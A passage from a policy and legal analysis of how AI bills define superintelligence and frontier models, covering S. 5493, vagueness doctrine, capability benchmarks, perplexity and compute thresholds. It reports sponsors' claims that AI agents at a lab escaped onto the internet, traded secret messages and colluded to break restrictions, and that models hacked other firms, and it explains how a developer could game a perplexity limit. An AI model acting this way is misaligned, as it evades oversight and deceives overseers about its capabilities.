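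Whether the bill covers such programs depends on how the list relates to the general phrase. A court might count a listed trait only if it could lead to superintelligence in the system concerned. The email filter would then be legal, because it could never become superintelligent. Or a court might treat the list as Congress's own decision about what could lead to superintelligence, in which case any system with a listed trait would be illegal, including the filter. If the six traits are only examples, prosecutors could add others, such as good long-term memory or skill at planning, which could also plausibly "lead to" superintelligence.

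The ban covers internal as well as external deployment, so it doesn't have the EU AI Act's gap for research models. It also refers to a "capacity", so a developer probably couldn't comply by training a model to refuse requests for help with AI research. The model would still have the capacity, and people are good at getting around refusals.

The table applies each part of the bill to the leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

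| Part of the bill | Leading models of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Arguable; depends on the list of tasks and on which people |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not covered |
| Has a precursor trait | Almost certainly covered |
| Trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Very probably covered, as GPT-4 already was in 2023 |

A small model could have a precursor trait without reaching the compute threshold. The pause would not affect a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the ban would apply to it if it could break into computers.

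### Does the bill ban AI that people already use?

Schlangen argues that it does. The argument has three premises:

1. The bill bans any system that displays a listed precursor trait.
2. The listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers.
3. Models already in use have at least one of these capacities.

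The bill therefore bans models already in use. Schlangen relies on the sponsors for the third premise, since they stated in a September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers".

The sponsors point out in their announcement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. They also describe an incident that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at the company found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

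The evidence on AI research is harder to apply. Schlangen observes that the wording does not qualify "automate" with an adverb, so a model that automates research meets the definition whether or not it greatly speeds up the work. But "automate the process" could mean automating all of it. A model that writes code and runs experiments automates parts of the process, while people at the laboratories still choose many of the questions.

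"Greatly accelerate" at least refers to something measurable. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2. If AI supplied just over half of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been just under 1.5, so AI made progress about a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If AI supplied the whole increase, it doubled the pace. The old pace already included some help from AI, so its full contribution may be larger.

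A doubling would surely count as a great acceleration, but whether an increase of a third would is open to argument. METR was also assessing a company, with its staff, chips and several models, while the bill's test is what "a system" can do. A prosecutor would have to show how much of the acceleration came from the particular model in the case.

So the objection succeeds, mainly because of hacking. The sponsors might not mind, since they listed these abilities as reasons to act, and Casar wanted Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. According to the summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could make a model legal again by removing the capability. That would be difficult in practice,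 because a model that finds security flaws so that programmers can fix them has the skill it would need to exploit them, and AI research consists largely of ordinary programming and statistics.

The best defence of the bill is that its breadth is deliberate. If Congress bans a harmless system by mistake, the public loses its benefits until Congress corrects the law, but if the ban is too narrow and somebody builds a superintelligence, Congress may have no chance to correct the mistake. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an online petition, attributes a version of this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. By the time anyone can prove that a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Laws also often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself,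 supported the ban because he thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

The argument from irreversible harm is a good reason to stop well short of the danger, but a weaker reason for this particular list, since it would equally support a broad licensing scheme. A broad ban would also do more harm than a temporary loss of convenience. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours an AI agency and is open to a pause, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he argued that a permanent, unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. The bill directs officials to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect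 without them.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build systems of greater combined "intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a capable independent authority that they could align, control and oversee them. These words are no clearer than "superintelligence", but uncertainty about their meaning has much less serious consequences for developers. A developer who is unsure whether the rule applies can ask the authority, and the worst likely result is a refusal, whereas a developer who is unsure about S. 5493 has to consider the possibility of prison.

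### Vague crimes

The constitutional vagueness doctrine requires Congress to write criminal laws that give the public fair notice and guide police, prosecutors and judges well enough that they don't simply choose whom to punish. A ban that covered every leading laboratory on its first day would make selective prosecution likely, because the Justice Department could hardly prosecute them all.

The leading modern case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which then carried a maximum sentence of ten years. A federal statute raised the sentence to at least fifteen years if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", which included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". One of Johnson's convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun,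 and the question was whether that was a violent felony.

The Supreme Court struck the clause down because it combined two uncertainties. Judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, not by what Johnson had done with the shotgun, and then decide how much risk was enough. The Court had tried and failed to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases.

Justice Antonin Scalia also rejected the argument that a vague law is constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. In 1921 the Court had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have violated it. Supporters of S. 5493 therefore can't defend the definition merely by describing a machine that everyone would call superintelligent.

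*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the reasoning to deportation. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, because of two burglary convictions. It argued that burglary was a "crime of violence", which the statute defined partly as a felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of force. The Court held 5–4 that this clause had the same two defects. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority thought it severe enough to apply the stricter test for criminal laws. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, did not join that part of the opinion and saw no good reason to treat deportation laws differently from other civil laws with severe penalties.

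Neither case rules out all imprecise wording. Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and juries apply such standards every day. This reasoning supports some parts of S. 5493 more than others. A jury can hear evidence that a particular model broke into a hospital's network. But to decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, it must imagine a future system and judge whether that system would exceed people in most tasks, with no settled list of tasks. That is uncomfortably close to what the clause in *Johnson* required.

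A court might still save the bill by interpreting it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague ban on depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. A judge could similarly confine S. 5493 to its more concrete traits. A new statute would also lack the history of the clause in *Johnson*, which courts had tried and failed for years to interpret.

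A vague law can be easier to defend if it requires proof of the defendant's knowledge or intent. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court wrote that such a requirement "may mitigate a law's vagueness", especially on the question of notice. Someone who intends to do what a law forbids is unlikely to be surprised by the prohibition. But Schlangen points out that S. 5493 punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

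Suppose engineers warn their chief executive that a model in training has a one-in-five chance of being able to break into secure networks. She continues the training, and the model turns out to have that ability. If the law required intent, she would have a strong defence, because she was hoping for a better chatbot. Under a recklessness test, she would have a much weaker defence, and fairly so, because she knew the risk.

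Now suppose she has the complete test results, which show that the model beats professionals at 48 tasks out of 100. She knows every relevant fact about the model, but she doesn't know whether a court will accept that list of tasks. A requirement of intent or recklessness protects people who are mistaken about the facts, but she is uncertain about what the word means. Only a requirement that she knew she was breaking the law would protect her fully, but it would make convictions rare and do little about prosecutors having too many possible defendants to choose from.

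### Levels and percentages

A statute could replace the uncertain term with a benchmark score. Marcus called the Sanders-Casar proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and warned that it would let authoritarians play games with the rules. Developers would have to be able to predict a usable score before training, since the bill bans development, and find it hard to manipulate. The score would also have to rise and fall with the danger a system poses.

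*Levels of AGI* (2023), an early attempt at a definition by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rates systems by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate scale distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. The paper classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the level below competent.

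The percentiles specify which people a model must outperform, which "exceeds human performance" does not. A model at the 95th percentile on 70 out of 100 tasks and at the 40th on the rest exceeds the median skilled person at most tasks but the best person at none. If Congress had written either percentile into S. 5493, lawyers would at least know which comparison to make. They could still argue about splitting translation into ten tasks, however, because the DeepMind paper did not supply a fixed list.

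In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025; covered in *AI Safety Newsletter #64*), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, using a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence tests.

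| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The models' abilities were uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing what it learned from one conversation to the next. Both models are now old, and the scoring method remains more useful than their scores.

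The total would be easy to game as a legal threshold. Suppose Congress banned systems that scored 90 or more, and a developer had a model at 93, including 8 for hearing and speech. If the developer sold a version without audio, the score would drop to 85, but the model would be just as good at hacking, and anyone could connect it to separate speech software. The equal weights also have little to do with danger. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure how close AI is to human cognition, not how much harm it can do. A model that can't hear or see may still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

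### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a very different measure on November 30, 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

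Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For *N* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. The average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

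Perplexity is especially attractive because developers can forecast it in a way that no intelligence test allows. It falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so a laboratory can train small models and extend the curve. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

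Perplexity doesn't provide a natural human benchmark, though. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to play the same guessing game. People did worse than even small models of the GPT-3 generation, which nobody would call superintelligent. A limit on "how far AI may exceed human ability" based on perplexity would therefore limit how far a new model may exceed older ones.

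A model's perplexity also depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both need 60 bits of information to encode the same 100-character passage, so they predict it equally well. One divides the passage into 20 tokens, at 3 bits each, and has a perplexity of 2³ = 8. The other divides it into 30 tokens, at 2 bits each, and has a perplexity of 2² = 4. Measuring bits per character removes the difference, since both models score 0.6. Regulators would also have to choose the passages and keep them secret.

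Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could make a model look less capable by mixing its predictions half and half with random guesses. That roughly halves the probability of each correct token, which nearly doubles the perplexity. The most probable next token stays the same, so a model that always picks that token writes exactly as well as before. An inspector with the model's weights would find this quickly, but one who relied on the company's figures would not.

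The point about reinforcement learning is more serious because it needs no trick. A laboratory that had reached the limit could stop training its model on text and have it practise breaking into computers instead. The model would get better at hacking, while its predictions of ordinary prose stayed the same or got slightly worse. A perplexity limit would then restrict the general learning that Altman and Brockman wanted to pace, but not one of the precursor traits in S. 5493.

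| Measure | Predictable before training | Hard to game | Tracks the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | No | Depends on the tasks chosen | Loosely |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No | No, since a developer can remove an ability | Loosely |
| Perplexity | Yes, fairly well | Only if inspectors have the model | Loosely, and less so after reinforcement learning |

Direct tests of the precursor traits would track the danger better. An evaluator can set up a copy of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in. But the model has to be trained before it can be tested, and S. 5493 makes development itself a crime, so a developer could learn from the test that it had already committed the offence. A law could avoid this problem by banning deployment of models that fail the test and requiring developers to delete them or lock them away, though a dangerous model would still have to exist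 for a while first. People who think even that is too risky have a reason to prefer the compute threshold, which a developer can check before training starts.

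## Who decides what a term means, and how it is kept current

Compute thresholds go out of date, however, so somebody needs the power to change them. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a set of comments for California officials, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect any law that isn't updated to drift from its target by default.

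### Four ways to change a number

The EU gives the most power to its executive. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It can raise or lower the threshold. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

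California's legislature kept the power to change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general do so by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state's technology department now only makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed none filed as of August 2026.

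The law also gives the department a list of criteria to consider, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces. They include how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Arnold and Bernardo had suggested four more, including how closely a measure tracks risk and how hard it is to circumvent. Neither of those two is on the list, so the department will probably find it easier to recommend another compute threshold than a test of dangerous abilities.

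The federal FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow". The official would have to choose the level that best covers models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. But when developers can do more with less compute, meeting that requirement usually takes a lower threshold. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted".

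S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution normally needs approval from both houses and the president's signature, as a statute does, so the secretary's proposal would mainly prompt Congress to consider the change.

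Suppose that in March 2028 a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below every general threshold in these laws, and the model is as good at breaking into hospital networks as the best models of the day. The table assumes that both federal bills have become law.

| Text | Who can change the threshold | Direction | What happens to the 2028 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | The Commission can designate this model, and lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ to cover others like it |
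| SB 53 | Legislature, advised by the technology department | Up or down | The department recommends a lower threshold by January 2029; a bill passed that autumn would normally take effect in January 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary | Up only | The Under Secretary can't cover the model and has to ask Congress to amend the act |
| S. 2938 | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal | Up or down | The secretary proposes a lower threshold, and nothing changes until Congress approves it |

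SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, shows that the power to lower one threshold may not be enough to keep a definition current. *Legal Considerations* notes that a state agency would have set the bill's compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor. At the rental price used earlier, training a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations costs about $8 million, so the agency could not have covered the model by lowering the compute threshold.

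The best defence of a raise-only power is that an official can't use it to extend the law to companies Congress never meant to regulate. Arnold and Bernardo take that concern seriously, as they do the risks of sudden changes and of agencies that lack expertise. They would limit overreach with a purpose clause, which restricts what future updates may cover. Congress could, for instance, let the Under Secretary lower the threshold to 10²⁴ but no further, and only for kinds of model that have shown a specified dangerous ability. That would protect an ordinary chatbot company nearly as well as the raise-only clause, and it would also cover the model in the example.

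### How an American agency changes a rule

Even an official with the power to lower a threshold would need time. The usual steps are as follows.

1. The agency drafts a proposal. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office called OIRA reviews it, which typically adds several months.
2. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments from the public.
3. It answers the comments and publishes a final rule.
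4. It waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.
5. Companies that object can sue.

*Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. Suppose a rule takes 18 months to finalize and takes effect six months later, the minimum delay in the FRONTIER Act. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it falls to an eighth over those two years. A compute threshold that matched a dangerous ability when the rule was proposed would be eight times too high when it took effect.

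An agency with "good cause" can skip the comment period or the wait before a rule takes effect, and the Bureau of Industry and Security skipped that wait for a chip rule in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline. But the delay gives engineers time to comment, and their comments may reveal a loophole before the rule takes effect.

### When is an electric motor small?

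Until 2024, if an agency reached the last of these steps, federal courts accepted its reading of an ambiguous statute as long as that reading was reasonable, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and give the agency's view weight only as far as they find it persuasive.

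*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term didn't settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

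Today a court would probably compare the two readings and choose the better one. The department could still argue that Congress, by asking for standards, had implicitly let it define the term, but that argument is weaker now. A statute on "the most advanced AI models" that named nobody to define them would invite the same lawsuit. If an agency set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a company whose model used 6 × 10²⁵ could argue that it was no longer among the most advanced, and a judge would decide whether the statute covered it.

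Congress can avoid much of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

When a statute expressly lets an agency define a term, the agency may add a proxy, such as a minimum salary, but it risks losing in court if the proxy replaces the term. Federal law, for example, exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay, and requires the labour secretary to define those terms by regulation "from time to time". In September 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that wording to uphold a rule that limited the exemption to people earning at least $684 a week. Two months later a judge in Texas struck down a newer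 rule that would have raised the minimum to $1,128. The judge thought the higher figure made salary matter more than the duties Congress had named.

Express delegation may also fail when the technology changes unexpectedly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses compute as its measure for ten years, then adds a capability test when a new kind of system needs very little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved such a large extension. The safest drafting would expressly allow the agency to replace compute with another measure.

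### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Later decisions suggest that agencies can still define terms if the statute gives them enough guidance. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms. The statute covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and a beginner had built a working pistol from one kit in 21 minutes. The justices read the statute themselves rather than deferring to the agency, and agreed that it covered at least some kits. They left harder cases for later. "May readily be converted" resembles "can easily be modified" in the bills on superintelligence, so a court might accept that the bills' wording covers a model that needed an afternoon's work, but struggle to decide whether it covers one that needed six months.

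*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025) offers more support for a definition that can change. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Congress had described "universal service" as an "evolving level of telecommunications services" that the Federal Communications Commission must set periodically in light of new technology, and had listed factors for it to consider. Opponents argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because the statute gave the Commission enough guidance. A law could define "frontier model" in much the same way, listing dangers for an agency to consider.

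In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Under either approach, a general verb was not enough to grant a very large power. An official who created a national licensing system under a power to "update technical conditions" would face a similar objection.

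### Courts, standards bodies, panels and companies

If a legislature names no agency to define a term, courts define it one case at a time, working from real facts that drafters don't have. But courts must wait for someone to sue, and the judgment may come too late. The Supreme Court ruled on the gun agency's 2022 rule three years after it was written. In that time, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability could have halved four times.

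Lawmakers often borrow definitions from private standards bodies, which have engineers. The statute on small electric motors, for example, referred to a standard that the manufacturers' association had published in 1987. The same association later sued over what the statute meant. An industry body knows the product best, but its members also have to pay for whatever the definition covers. If a statute names one edition of a standard, as this one did, its definition will become outdated when that edition does. California avoids this by adopting future editions of the standard for self-driving levels, but that lets a private committee change the law without a vote.

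Expert panels can be more independent. American health insurers must cover preventive services recommended by a panel of outside experts, so the panel in effect decides which prevention is worthwhile. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the health secretary can dismiss the panel's members and review their recommendations before they take effect. Within weeks, the secretary postponed one of the panel's meetings. An AI panel with binding powers would probably need similar supervision under American law, so its independence would depend on the politician supervising it. A purely advisory panel avoids that problem, but officials can ignore its advice.

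The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers a large role in judging whether the biggest developers manage catastrophic risk well enough. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and a way to keep them current, and the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This could update the tests faster than rulemaking would. But if developers can choose among verifiers, a verifier has a commercial reason to offer an easier test, which may be why the bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest.

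The company can update a definition fastest. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, without prescribing a standard. A developer that materially changes the framework containing these thresholds must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a developer classes a model as dangerous if it completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its next model completes 45 per cent. The developer could raise the threshold to 60 per cent and explain that the old tasks were too easy, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that was true.

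### Regulating the company instead of the model

A legislature can also try to depend less on the disputed word. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, instead of models above a compute threshold. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does, such as how it guards its models and uses unreleased ones internally. A threshold based on total spending would also apply however a company divided its compute between training and reasoning.

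Arnold and Bernardo had argued the opposite two months earlier. In their view, the special problems come from the models, whose developers vary widely, and compute tracks those problems better than company size does. Both sides seem right about different duties. Security rules and whistleblower protections fit a company because they apply before any particular model exists, but a report on what a model can do has to be about that model.

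The strongest objection to spending and revenue tests is that they are proxies too. The company with the $8 million model in the earlier example would fall below any plausible spending threshold. These amounts are also harder to measure than they seem. The FRONTIER Act counts spending "attributable to" AI development and related work. If a company builds a $4 billion data centre and uses a fifth of it for training, its accountants might attribute $800 million to AI development, which is under the bill's $1 billion threshold. If they attributed the whole building, the total would be well over the threshold.

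### Regulating uses and harms

Laws on hiring, credit or housing can cover harmful decisions without anyone deciding whether a model is at the frontier. Maldonado would keep such laws separate from frontier laws, since discrimination and misuse of data depend on how people use a system. That makes sense for harms a court can put right, because a rejected applicant can get another hearing whichever model the employer used.

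The main objection is that some harms come too fast or are too large for this approach. A law against causing an epidemic doesn't help once one has started if the model's developer is bankrupt or the attacker is dead. Rules on use also need definitions of their own, as Colorado found when it had to define "materially influence". But they depend on something people can observe, which is easier to judge than how intelligent a system is.

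A variation borrowed from chemicals law depends on whether regulators are already familiar with a product. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on it is "new" and needs review. *Legal Considerations* suggests that frontier models could likewise leave the category once officials understood them. The definition would then update automatically, but familiar products are not always safe. The chemicals list began with some 60,000 substances already on the market, and most went decades without a safety review.

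### Clauses against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to fall just outside a definition. American tax law disregards some transactions that have no real purpose or effect other than saving tax. Britain's general anti-abuse rule lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage from arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, but the authority must first ask an independent panel for an opinion.

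An AI law could let a regulator disregard any step that was taken mainly to avoid a threshold and made no real difference to the model or the business. For example, if a cloud company sold a developer $1.5 billion of computing for $600 million and took shares for the rest, so that the developer's recorded spending stayed under $1 billion, the regulator could count the full $1.5 billion. It could also add up the compute for two models that a developer trained separately only in order to merge them.

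The clause would be less effective against a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, because that developer really has trained a slightly smaller model, just as someone who works fewer hours to stay in a lower tax band has earned less. Nvidia's A800 is harder to classify because Nvidia really did slow its connection, but did so to escape the rule.

The strongest objection to such a clause is that it brings back the question the threshold was meant to avoid, which is how dangerous a model is. A tax court can compare an artificial loss with a person's actual income, but a judge would often have to assess how dangerous a redesigned model is to decide whether it defeats the purpose of an AI law. The clause is therefore safer for reporting duties and civil penalties than for crimes. A panel like the British one would help because companies could learn the limits from its opinions.

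### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a definition. S. 2938 would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A draft House bill of June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After that, states could have written their own definitions if the federal one was out of date.

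When a law comes up for renewal, lawmakers may let it expire instead of updating its definitions. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, defining some of them by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed enough of those features to keep selling similar rifles. Congress could have improved the definition when the ban came up for renewal in 2004, but it let the ban lapse.

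A law would be safer if its numerical threshold expired but its duties continued. The threshold could fall by half every two years unless the legislature or an agency set a different one. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would have a reason to ask for a review, and newer, more efficient models would no longer fall outside the law because officials did nothing. The automatic threshold would sometimes be too low, and developers of harmless models would have to file reports until someone corrected it.
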